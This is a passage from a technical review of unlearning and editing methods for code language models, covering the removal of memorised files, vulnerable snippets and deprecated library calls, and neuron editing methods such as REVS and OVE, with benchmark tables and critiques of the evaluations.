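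Jiang and colleagues first trained CodeLlama on the copied files and vulnerable snippets for ten epochs, or passes through the data, mixed with about nine times as much other code. Most unlearning benchmarks plant their forget set in this way, according to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026). Planting ensures that the model has something to forget, but a recent memory from a short round of training may be easier to remove than one acquired during the model's original training. Some of the files may also have been in the original training data, so the model's memories of them could come from both rounds of training.

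The experiment also lacks a control model that never trained on the files. Such a model would still match some of the text by chance. The control models of Shan and colleagues had overlaps of 0.07 to 0.09 with their forget sets, more than the 0.05 that PROD reached under attack. A model treated with PROD may therefore reproduce less of the original text than one that never trained on it, although the two experiments used different files and prompts.

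PROD performed much worse when Shan and colleagues tested it on their own planted examples. They tried six kinds of prompt, three of which included part of the hidden code, and generated up to 30 completions for each of 300 targets. The table shows how many targets had at least one completion that copied 50 or more consecutive tokens.

| Model and code collection | Fall in overlap | Copied before | Copied after PROD | Copied by control | HumanEval+ before / after |
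|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeSearchNet | 53% | 201 | 63 | 11 | 78 / 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, The Stack | 10% | 188 | 144 | 50 | 91 / 88 |
| CodeLlama-7B, CodeSearchNet | 33% | 253 | 147 | 11 | 38 / 30 |
| CodeLlama-7B, The Stack | 13% | 262 | 212 | 63 | 36 / 38 |

In every setting, far more code survived than in the control. Ability declined modestly, and most where PROD caused the most forgetting. In the Qwen model on CodeSearchNet, PROD also made other code harder to predict, whether or not it resembled the forget set. The prediction loss rose by 6 percent on code that did and by 5 percent on ordinary retained code.

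These figures probably understate what PROD can do. Shan and colleagues trained for only 10 to 13 updates, little more than one pass through the targets, whereas Jiang and colleagues made ten passes. Shan and colleagues also set α to 0.2 and the cut to 0.9, although Jiang and colleagues had found that 0 and 0.8 worked better. Both studies found that PROD can make a model forget code without destroying the model. Neither establishes how much training is needed to forget a given file, or how much that training degrades the model.

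Shan and colleagues got much stronger results on the same targets with UNBIND, their own steering method. At one layer, UNBIND measures how far an activation h lies in a direction typical of the forgotten code. If this amount, a(h), reaches a threshold, it replaces h with

h − κ·a(h)·v

where κ is the strength and v is a separate direction, chosen to make the forgotten tokens less likely. UNBIND reduced overlap by 97 to 99 percent, left at most two of the 300 targets with a copied run of 50 tokens, and cost at most two HumanEval+ problems. The threshold is essential. When Shan and colleagues applied v at every position, the models solved no MBPP+ problems in three of the four settings.

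However, anyone who has the weights can switch UNBIND off, as with any steering method. It also lowers overlap to about 5 percent of its level before the planted training, so it could leave a trace, as CodeEraser might.

### Whether the vulnerability is gone

Overlap suits copyright better than security. The forgetting score for the vulnerable snippets is the average of two measures:

score = ½ [(1 − BLEU) + share of completions that pass a static analyser]

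A static analyser checks code for known insecure patterns without running it. The BLEU half can penalise a correct repair, because vulnerable code and its patched version are often nearly identical in structure (*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, 2026). Some flaws can be fixed by changing only a keyword or constant, according to *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026).

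Suppose one model repairs every snippet by changing a single token. Its BLEU might be 0.9 and its pass rate 1, which gives a score of 0.55. A second model rewords every snippet but leaves half of the flaws. With a BLEU of 0.1 and a pass rate of 0.5, it scores 0.70, so the benchmark would rank the less secure model higher. Jiang and colleagues do not report BLEU and pass rate separately, so PROD's ratio of 0.704 could reflect safer code, different wording or both.

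The analyser also misses some problems. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), which tested how well models repair insecure code, gives the example of a program that hashes passwords with MD5, a broken hash function. A model can delete the MD5 call and store the password in plain text, which removes the insecure pattern but makes the program worse. The study therefore counted a repair as successful only if a correct pattern had replaced the insecure one. An empty completion would fail this test but get full marks on both halves of the PROD score.

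Low overlap is also weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. In experiments on ordinary text, *ShadowBench* (2026) applied NPO with a KL penalty to Qwen3-8B. Overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still answered 65 percent of the indirect questions correctly. *BLADE* (2026) adds a language model as a judge because a model can paraphrase memorised content without matching its words. A paraphrase may be acceptable when the target is a copied file, but an insecure database query rewritten with new variable names may still have the same vulnerability.

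A better test would check security and function on the same completions. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) measures both on one dataset. Jiang and colleagues measure function only on HumanEval, which is separate from the vulnerable snippets, so their scores do not show how many completions that pass the analyser would also work.

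## Outdated library functions: replacing them or forgetting them

An outdated library call usually has one repair, named in the library's documentation, whereas a vulnerable snippet may have many. When library maintainers want programmers to stop using a function, they mark it as deprecated, recommend a replacement and often delete the old function in a later version. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model trained on older code may still write `torch.gels`, which will stop the program with an error in any version that has removed it.

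Outdated calls can also be a security problem, because libraries sometimes change functions to apply security patches, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. However, none of the benchmarks for outdated calls separates these cases from harmless renamings.

### How often models write outdated calls

Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that called one of these functions, cut each off just before the line with the call, and had seven models write the next line. Among the completions that used either function of the pair, 25 to 37 percent used the old one, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, 37.4 percent, but only 13.2 percent of its completions used either function, so the old one appeared in about 5 percent of all its completions.

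The surrounding code strongly affected which version of a function the models used. When the prompt came from a program that used the old function, 70 to 90 percent of the relevant completions also used the old function, compared with 9 to 18 percent when the program used the new one. For PyTorch, the rate of outdated completions was high in most models, at about 50 to 70 percent. PyTorch had moved many linear-algebra functions to a new module without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gives little hint of which version is right.

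Wang and colleagues proposed a tool, ReplaceAPI, that leaves the model unchanged. It searches each completion for old functions, substitutes the new name and has the model rewrite the rest of the line. It corrected more than 85 percent of the outdated completions in every open model they tested, and any method that changes the weights has to improve on that result.

### One context, several plausible completions

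Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, give the example of a function that checks whether an object has reached its goal position. They sampled five completions from a code model. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, and one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`. The other three compared the positions in different ways, with functions such as `torch.abs`, `torch.isclose` and `torch.all`. All five are plausible continuations of the code, though they do not compute exactly the same thing.

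Editing raises P(y | x), the probability of a line y that uses the named replacement, given the preceding code x. Unlearning lowers P(y_d | x), the probability of the line with the deprecated call, without specifying a replacement. Suppose the five samples reflect the model's true probabilities, with 0.2 for the deprecated `torch.norm`, 0.2 for its replacement `torch.linalg.norm` and 0.6 for everything else. A perfect edit would raise the probability of `torch.linalg.norm` to 1 and reduce the others to 0. Unlearning that removed `torch.norm` and kept the other options in proportion would give `torch.linalg.norm` a probability of 0.25 and everything else 0.75.

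Editing suits an old function with only one sensible replacement. If programmers have several to choose from, editing may remove good code along with the bad.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit a model

The best-known editing methods were developed to change facts a model has learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single association, for example so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

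The procedure begins with causal tracing, which looks for the layers the answer depends on. The experimenter garbles the tokens of the subject, "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer give the answer, then restores its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For facts, this pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject, which is also where edits worked best.

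ROME then treats one such layer as a lookup table. The layer's output is Wk, where k lists the activations of its neurons and the columns of the matrix W are their output vectors. The activations at the last token of the subject serve as the key, k\*. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, gradient descent next finds a value v\*, an output that makes the model give the new answer when it takes the place of the layer's own output. The last step changes W so that the key produces this value:

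W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where uᵀk\* = 1

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. This structure can reveal the edit, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. If k\* = (1, 0), v\* = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0), the edited layer returns (0, 1) for k\*, as intended. It still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1), but it now returns (0, 1.4) for the key (0.6, 0.8), because that key overlaps with k\*. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME limits such side effects by choosing u using statistics on the keys in a large body of text.

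MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each change across several layers. It can also store many facts at once, whereas ROME handles one at a time.

ROME worked well for editing facts. Meng and colleagues found that after a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new fact even when prompts were reworded, and its answers about most similar subjects stayed the same. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-J learned every new fact but answered nearly 90 percent of prompts about similar subjects incorrectly.

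### The first tests on code models

Code turned out to be much harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CLMEEval in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* and used it to test six editors on three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One part of the benchmark contains 21,055 programming requests with Python answers from Stack Overflow, and the other contains 16,020 functions to summarise in words. The edits are general corrections, not replacements for outdated calls. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for CodeLlama-7B on the programming requests. For unrelated requests, a match means the edited model gave the same answer as the original.

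| Method | Edited request | Same request reworded | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 48.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 8.2 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 93.7 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| A-GRACE | 93.6 | 64.5 | 37.5 |

ROME and MEMIT changed nearly every unrelated answer. Exact match is a strict test, but a looser measure of overlap with the original answers also fell from 99 percent to 2 percent or less. Li and colleagues did not run causal tracing. They cite earlier work that found almost no link between the layers causal tracing identifies and the success of an edit, and they used settings that others had chosen for Llama 2. CodeLlama has the same architecture as Llama 2, so poor settings probably don't explain its results, though they may have contributed to the poor results in the other two models.

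GRACE avoids this damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It stores each correction in a table beside the model and applies it when the internal representation of a new prompt's last token is close enough to a stored one. This worked for the exact request but failed for reworded ones, because rewording often moved the representation as far as a change of subject did.

Li and colleagues tried to solve this with A-GRACE, which averages the representations of all the tokens and passes the result through a small network trained to place rewordings close together and unrelated requests further apart. They report much better generalisation with little loss elsewhere, which is true for the summaries. For code generation, exact matches on reworded requests rose to an average of 61 percent across the three models, but matches on unrelated requests fell from about 91 percent to 37 percent,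 evidently because the network treated many different requests as the same one.

### Editing only the layers specific to a function

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editors on real outdated calls. They started from the 145 pairs of Wang and colleagues and kept a prompt only if the model wrote the old call in all three runs. This left 905 to 1,401 prompts for each of three models. They tested each edit on the edited prompt, on a reworded version, and on different code in which the original model had used the same old function. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The first three columns show the percentage of completions with the new function, and the last shows how often the model still made the expected call in unrelated code.

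| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Different code | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

ROME and MEMIT barely worked, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of a clear subject. A fact links a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to an answer, and the subject's last token provides a natural key. The need for `torch.linalg.svd` may depend on many lines of code, and another program could need the same call without sharing any of those lines.

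AdaLoRA was the most successful of the ten methods at introducing the new function, but it changed about half of the calls in unrelated code. It is a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains small matrices that are added to them. AdaLoRA gives more trainable parameters to the parts of the model that matter most for the task.

Lin and colleagues therefore developed AdaLoRA-L, which edits only some of the layers. For each layer i, they calculate an importance score

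S_i = (1/n) Σ_j (∂L/∂w_ij)²

where L is the loss on the tokens of the new function's name and the sum runs over the layer's n editable weights. A high score means that small changes to the layer would strongly affect the call. Layers with high scores for every function presumably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. It edits the layers that score highly only for the function in question. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which has 36 layers, it froze eight and edited eight.

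Restricting the edit in this way raised the score on unrelated code from 49 to 88 percent without weakening the edit. It is less clear that the method found where the model stores its knowledge of each function, because a large gradient shows only that a layer can influence the call. Part of the benefit may also come simply from editing fewer layers, since Lin and colleagues found that editing more layers did more damage to unrelated code.

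ReplaceAPI still did better on different code and on unrelated code. The main argument for AdaLoRA-L is that changing only the function's name may not be enough. For instance, `torch.svd` returns a matrix V, while `torch.linalg.svd` returns its conjugate transpose, so swapping the names can give wrong results. On the edited prompts, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole correct line in 64 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for ReplaceAPI. But this advantage disappeared on different code, where the figures were 21 and 23 percent. The edit seems to have taught the model particular lines more than how to use the new function in general.

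Speed is a better reason to edit the model. ReplaceAPI took 3.3 seconds per completion with this model, compared with 1.6 seconds for AdaLoRA-L. ReplaceAPI also has to wait for a full completion before checking it, which is a nuisance in a code editor that shows suggestions as the model writes them. But of the two methods, outsiders can use only ReplaceAPI on a closed model.

### Forgetting the old call without naming a replacement

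Liu and colleagues tested unlearning with a benchmark called MUDAPIBench. They also began with the 145 pairs, and collected 65,596 pieces of public code that use the new functions. They cut each piece off before the call and sampled five completions from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, StarCoder2-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. They kept a prompt for a given model only if at least one completion contained the old call. Without this filter, an unlearning method could seem to remove behaviour that the model never had. At most 81 of the 145 pairs remained for any one model.

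The forget sets contain 7,746 prompts across the three models, and a further 7,660 prompts test the same functions in other code. For every prompt in the forget sets, Liu and colleagues also chose a line to retain. They took the model's own five completions, found the most common function other than the deprecated one, and kept a line that used it. In the `torch.norm` example, that line used `torch.abs`.

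They then compared eight unlearning methods, with AdaLoRA-L as an editing baseline. The methods were gradient ascent, the KL constraint, DPO, NPO, SimNPO, PROD, gradient difference and random-label fine-tuning. PROD replaces each unwanted token with the model's own next choices. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained lines, and random-label fine-tuning trains the model to answer the forget prompts with unrelated text.

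The table shows average percentages across the three models, calculated from the published scores. The first three columns of figures come from prompts that the methods did not train on. "Other calls kept" is the share of alternative functions in the original five completions, such as `torch.abs`, that reappear in five new ones. "Unrelated calls kept" measures agreement with the original model on similar code that involves neither function of the pair.

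| Method | Old call | Replacement | Other calls kept | Unrelated calls kept | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.8 | 17.1 | – | 100 | 47.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.8 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 65.1 | 42.9 |
| Gradient difference | 3.7 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 85.6 | 46.8 |
| KL constraint | 8.5 | 17.9 | 32.8 | 75.8 | 45.9 |
| Random labels | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.3 | 48.5 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 11.0 | 23.2 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
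| NPO | 13.7 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 93.1 | 48.2 |
| SimNPO | 3.7 | 7.8 | 25.5 | 61.3 | 38.8 |
| PROD | 8.6 | 11.4 | 32.6 | 71.3 | 41.7 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.5 | 66.4 | 4.9 | 47.6 | 3.9 |

Random-label training almost eliminated the old calls but destroyed most of the models' coding ability. In the `torch.norm` example, four of its five completions were empty. NPO did the least damage but left nearly half of the old calls in place. Gradient difference removed 88 percent of the old calls with almost no change in HumanEval scores, and Liu and colleagues judge it the best compromise.

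The column for other calls is the least reliable. It lacks a score for five fresh samples from the original model, which would also miss some of the earlier functions by chance. The overall averages also do not match the results for individual libraries. Random-label training scores 37 percent for StarCoder2 overall, but at most 2.3 percent on each of four libraries with many examples. Small differences in this column therefore mean little. The very low score of AdaLoRA-L is more believable, because a model that writes the named replacement most of the time can seldom write anything else. In the `torch.norm` example, all five of its completions used `torch.linalg.norm`.

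### Two very different results for AdaLoRA-L

Lin and colleagues report that AdaLoRA-L hardly affected general coding ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 46.9 percent of HumanEval problems before editing and 46.3 percent after. But when Liu and colleagues tested the same method, the same model's score fell from 51.8 to 4.3 percent, and DeepSeek-Coder's from 57.3 percent to zero. Three researchers, including Lin, worked on both papers, so the second team is unlikely to have misunderstood the method.

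The number of edits is a more likely explanation. Lin and colleagues appear to make and test each edit separately, at about four seconds per edit. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to large-scale editing that repeatedly pushes the model towards fixed replacements. If they are right, AdaLoRA-L may suit correcting one function but not updating a model after years of library changes. Neither paper measures how the damage grows as edits accumulate.

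### Why gradient difference did well

For a prompt x with a deprecated completion y_d and a retained completion y_r, the loss for gradient difference can be written as

L_GD = −L_LM(y_d | x) + L_LM(y_r | x)

where L_LM is again the ordinary training loss.

Both terms apply to the same prompt, so in the `torch.norm` example, each step lowers the probability of the line with `torch.norm` and raises that of a line with `torch.abs`. Plain gradient ascent lowers the first probability without specifying what should replace the line. Since the model already wrote the `torch.abs` line fairly often, it does not have to change much. Consistent with this, gradient difference left the models' measured internal activations close to the original, while random-label training altered them substantially.

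Gradient difference therefore combines forgetting with promoting a particular line of code. That line often contains the official replacement, which may be why Qwen2.5-Coder used the replacement in 36 percent of completions on new prompts after unlearning, up from 20 percent. In StarCoder2, the old call fell from 28 to 4 percent, but the replacement only rose from 14.5 to 15.1 percent, so other code mostly took the old call's place.

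The comparison also favours gradient difference because only this method and the KL constraint used the retained lines, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. NPO preserved more of the original behaviour without this data, and Shan and colleagues got good results with SimNPO after adding a retain set. Training NPO on the same retained lines would be a fairer test.

Gradient difference took an average of 8.3 hours per model on one GPU and needed less than 14 gigabytes of memory. This is far more than a single edit needs, but reasonable for thousands of examples covering dozens of functions. On new prompts, 14 to 21 percent of completions for SciPy functions still used the old call, compared with 0.5 to 2.4 percent for TensorFlow.

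### Functions that became outdated after training

Old calls were harder to remove when the library had deprecated the function after the model's training data ended. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still wrote 16.0 percent of these calls, compared with 3.5 percent for functions that were already deprecated. For DeepSeek-Coder the figures were 12.2 and 1.7 percent. StarCoder2 also used the official replacement in only 2.3 percent of completions for the newly deprecated functions, compared with 15.4 percent for the others.

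Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference. If a function was already deprecated, the data probably included programs that had switched to the new one, so the model had an alternative to use. If the function was still current, the data showed it as correct practice and may have contained little or nothing about its successor.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three functions in StarCoder2 and seven in DeepSeek-Coder. Some of these may have been difficult for other reasons, as SciPy functions were. Qwen2.5-Coder could not provide evidence either way because all the functions tested on it had become outdated before its training data ended.

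Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison for AdaLoRA-L in DeepSeek-Coder, with six functions deprecated after the cutoff. When a function was deprecated made little difference, except that edits for the later ones carried over slightly less well to different code. This fits the explanation, since an edit supplies the new function's name, so the model does not need to know it already. This matters in practice because every deprecation after a model's release falls into the harder group.

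### Contrastive unlearning

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, combine forgetting with a named replacement. Their method, CURE, adds a second term to an existing unlearning loss:

L_CURE = L_unl + λL_ctr

L_ctr = −log σ(A(y⁺) − A(y⁻))

Here y⁻ is a completion with the old call, y⁺ is the same completion with the replacement, and A is the average log-probability per token. L_unl is the loss of either PROD or SimNPO, and λ is 1. The contrastive term L_ctr is 0.69 when the two completions are equally likely per token. Once A(y⁺) exceeds A(y⁻) by 3, it falls to 0.05 and has little further effect. L_ctr therefore trains the model to prefer the replacement to the old call, but does not require the replacement to become certain.

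For prompts taken from outdated programs, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced y⁺ by rewriting the code with the correct function. The table shows how StarCoder2-3B completed the prompts in the forget set, in percent.

| Training | Old call | Replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
| PROD | 11.7 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2 | 51.6 | 44.2 |

When PROD alone removed an old call, the model usually wrote something other than the replacement. Adding the contrastive term nearly tripled the use of the replacement and reduced the old calls further. It also restored some of the coding ability lost with PROD. StarCoder2 solved 18.0 percent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt before unlearning, 14.5 percent after PROD and 15.2 percent after CURE. The remaining loss is about a sixth of StarCoder2's original score, though Tran and colleagues call it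 minor.

These results come from prompts that the method trained on. The separate test prompts came from programs that already used the new functions, and the original models wrote the old call for only 5 to 11 percent of these prompts. CURE reduced this rate and increased the use of replacements, but the test leaves out the harder case of new code written in an old style. MUDAPIBench is more demanding because the original model wrote the old call for every prompt, but Liu and colleagues did not test CURE on it. No direct comparison with gradient difference exists.

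The results of the two studies are also hard to combine. Tran and colleagues found that PROD removed more old calls than SimNPO, while Liu and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different data and SimNPO settings, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. In the `torch.norm` example, Tran and colleagues would count a completion with `torch.abs` as a mismatch, because it contains neither the old function nor its official replacement. Liu and colleagues would count it as behaviour worth keeping. Whether the completion is good depends on whether the finished program works, but neither group ran the completed programs.

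## Suppressing memorised passages by editing a few neurons

ROME and MEMIT need a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to identify which association to change. A memorised passage often has no subject, but the researcher knows which token comes next at every point, so they can search for neurons that promote that token and edit them. A small edit could delete the passage if only a few neurons store it. If it is stored across much of the network, the edit may only block one way of producing it.

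### Early searches for memorised text

Early work focused on private data. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) describes a hypothesis behind this work, that some of a model's parameters learn patterns shared by many examples while others mainly memorise unusual ones. If so, researchers could find the memorising units and switch them off. DEPN, a method by Wu and colleagues (2023), did this by setting "privacy neurons" to zero.

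Later tests cast doubt on whether such neurons are specific to one passage. In 2024, Chang and colleagues compared several methods for locating them. According to a summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods found neurons that contributed to a memorised passage, but removing those neurons often disturbed other memorised passages too.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation, including five that zero whole neurons and six that zero individual weights. Before any change, the open model Pythia-6.9B reproduced 89 percent of a set of memorised passages. Zeroing neurons chosen by their activations cut this to 7 percent, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.5 to 25.5. BalancedSubnet, a new method that zeroes individual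 weights, also left about 7 percent but did less damage, raising perplexity to 22.7. It searches for weights that matter to the memorised passages, with a penalty for choosing those that are needed for other text. The test counted only exact copies under greedy decoding.

A long passage may not be stored in a single place. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises research in which certain tokens in the prefix acted as triggers. The lower layers encoded a few influential tokens of the continuation, and the model filled the gaps with its general language ability. In a software licence, for example, the model might need only a few distinctive words to supply the grammar between them. Any edit that removed that grammar would also harm other text.

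Even an accurate search may not show where to edit, since causal tracing is a poor guide to where edits of facts succeed.

### Lowering a token's rank with REVS

*REVS* (Rank Editing in the Vocabulary Space; Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) keeps the located neurons but changes which tokens they promote. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. REVS targets the two rarest tokens in a secret. It finds layers whose output ranks a target token highly, then picks neurons that are very active and strongly associated with that token. In each neuron, it sets the token's score to a low value and converts all the scores back into an output vector. The conversion is inexact, so REVS adjusts the score and repeats the conversion until the token's rank is low enough. In GPT-J, the aim was a rank of about 37,500 out of 50,400.

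Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on email addresses that GPT-J and Llama-3-8B had memorised in their original training. They gave a target token with rank r in the model's predictions a score of r/100, up to a maximum of 1. Each address received the higher of its two target tokens' scores, because one missing token makes the address wrong. If the two tokens ranked 20th and 60th, the address scored 0.6. Specificity was the share of other memorised addresses that the model still reproduced after the edits.

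On GPT-J, REVS scored 97 percent for forgetting and 69 percent for specificity. In a separate comparison on the same model, zeroing five neurons scored 74 and 0 percent, while zeroing one scored 7 and 32 percent. Zeroing therefore destroyed most of the other addresses before it removed the targets. REVS did far better, but it still lost nearly a third of the others after edits for dozens of addresses, evidently because the neurons it changed served more than one text. REVS was less effective on Llama-3-8B, where it scored 60 and 66 percent.

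### How Output Vector Editing chooses neurons

Hakimi and colleagues' Output Vector Editing (OVE) also rewrites output vectors but makes far fewer changes. It begins with one token of the passage, called the anchor. The model receives the true text before the anchor, and the edit is meant to make the anchor less likely. Common function words, punctuation and single letters cannot be anchors.

OVE then scores each feed-forward layer by

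layer score = (u_t · m) / max_w (u_w · m)

where m is the layer's output, u_w is the column of the final matrix for token w, and t is the anchor token. If a layer gives the anchor token a score of 3 and its highest-scoring token a 4, the layer score is 0.75. OVE keeps up to five layers with scores above 0.2.

In each of these layers, it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual stream just after the layer. It keeps only those whose output vector has the anchor token among its 50 highest-scoring or 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens matter because a neuron with a negative activation promotes the tokens that its output vector scores negatively.

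### The least-squares edit

Suppose a selected neuron has activation a and output vector v. The product u·v, where u is the anchor token's column, is the token's projection, and a(u·v) is the neuron's direct contribution to the token's score. OVE requests a new projection

q = −β · sign(a) · |u·v|

with the strength β set to 20. It also asks for every other token's projection to stay the same. These requests conflict, because an output vector in OLMo-7B has only 4,096 numbers and they determine the projections of 50,304 tokens. OVE therefore chooses the change that comes closest overall, measured by the sum of squared errors:

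Δv = argmin_z ‖Uᵀz − δe‖² = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u, where δ = q − u·v

Here U is the final matrix, and e has a 1 for the anchor token and a 0 for every other token. The anchor token's projection changes by only a fraction of the request,

c = uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹u

which depends on the token and the final matrix, but not on the neuron. Across the whole vocabulary these fractions add up to 4,096, so the average in OLMo-7B is about 8 percent.

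Suppose the activation is 2 and the projection is 0.5, so the contribution is 1.0. OVE's target projection is −10, a change of −10.5.

| Share of the change realised | Actual change | New projection | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.05 | −0.55 | −1.10 |
| 2% | −0.21 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The edit multiplies the neuron's positive contribution to the token by 1 − 21c, where c is the fraction realised. The contribution becomes negative only if c is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so the neuron still promotes the token at 2 percent but works against it at 10 percent.

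The experiments fit this calculation. When Hakimi and colleagues edited at a single anchor, all 28 passages with a typical realised share below 5 percent remained recoverable, compared with 43 percent of the 256 passages with a share of at least 20 percent. The two groups also differed in their words and neurons, so the realised share may not explain the whole gap.

The choice of anchor therefore strongly affects how many passages remain recoverable. The main version of OVE scores each possible anchor by the expected drop in the token's contribution, divided by the size of the weight change. It edits at the best anchor, rescores the rest on the edited model and repeats until it has used its budget of updates. In a test with one anchor and at most five updates, the best-scoring anchor left 50 percent of passages recoverable, compared with 64 percent for the first eligible anchor and 81 percent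 for the rarest token. With REVS, by contrast, Ashuach and colleagues got their best results from the rarest tokens.

### Results on OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues tested OVE on text from books and web pages, not on code. They searched 10 million sentences of OLMo-7B's training data for memorised 20-token passages. A quick screen, which gave the model the true text before each prediction, found 6,831 candidates. When the model had to continue from the prefix alone, it came close to the original in only 634 cases and matched it exactly in 336. Part of the drop comes from a stricter threshold, a BLEU score of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The rest shows how much a test can exaggerate memorisation when it gives the model the true text before each prediction. The accuracy measure used with CodeEraser has the same problem.

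The table gives the percentage of the 634 passages that remained recoverable after each was edited separately. A passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 outputs comes close to the original.

| Method | Average updates | Greedy output only | Any of 21 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, one anchor | 2.8 | 41.0 | 63.6 |
| OVE, up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| OVE, up to 20 updates | 19.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
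| REVS | 376.0 | 12.6 | 32.0 |
| Zeroing the neurons OVE selected | 5.0 | 49.8 | 71.9 |
| OVE edits to random neurons | 5.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

With at most five updates, OVE left 24.45 percent of passages recoverable, compared with 32.02 percent for REVS, which made about 75 times as many updates. Two control experiments show that both the choice of neurons and the way they are changed matter. Applying the same edit to random neurons had no effect, and zeroing the neurons OVE had selected left nearly three times as many passages recoverable as editing them did.

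The comparison with REVS is less clear. Hakimi and colleagues let REVS edit one token at the first eligible anchor, although its original version edits the two rarest tokens of a secret. When OVE also used that anchor, it left 63.6 percent of passages recoverable, about twice as many as REVS did. OVE's lead therefore seems to come from choosing good anchors and using several of them, which might also help REVS. OVE also had an advantage because 240 of the 634 passages were used to develop it.

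### Recovery under different decoding procedures

REVS looks slightly better than OVE under greedy decoding but worse when the model has 21 attempts. Of these, one is greedy, 15 are random samples under three settings, and five come from beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of only the most probable token.

In one case, a variant of OVE that promotes the end-of-text token made the model output nothing under greedy decoding when asked to continue a passage from *Paradise Lost*. The removal looked complete, but beam search recovered all 20 tokens.

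When Hakimi and colleagues increased the number of outputs from 21 to 76 on a subset of 100 passages, the share recoverable after five OVE updates rose from 25 to 29 percent, and for REVS it rose from 28 to 42 percent. A longer search might recover still more.

### Results on other models

OVE's lead over REVS did not carry over to the three other models. The table shows the percentage of passages recoverable in 21 outputs.

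| Model | OVE, up to 5 updates | OVE, up to 20 updates | REVS | Zeroing, one anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.5 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 86.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 90.2 | 84.4 | 36.1 | 97.6 |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.7 | 65.3 | 14.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 93.3 |

OVE barely worked on OLMo-1B, even with the larger budget. Hakimi and colleagues had chosen its settings on OLMo-7B and did not adjust them for other models, so tuning might narrow the gap. On Llama 2, REVS achieved its low figure, but its edits also multiplied perplexity by about 2.4 on average and lowered accuracy on three general tests by 4 to 9 percentage points. OVE left both almost unchanged. Zeroing was the least effective method on every model.

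### Side effects and repeated edits

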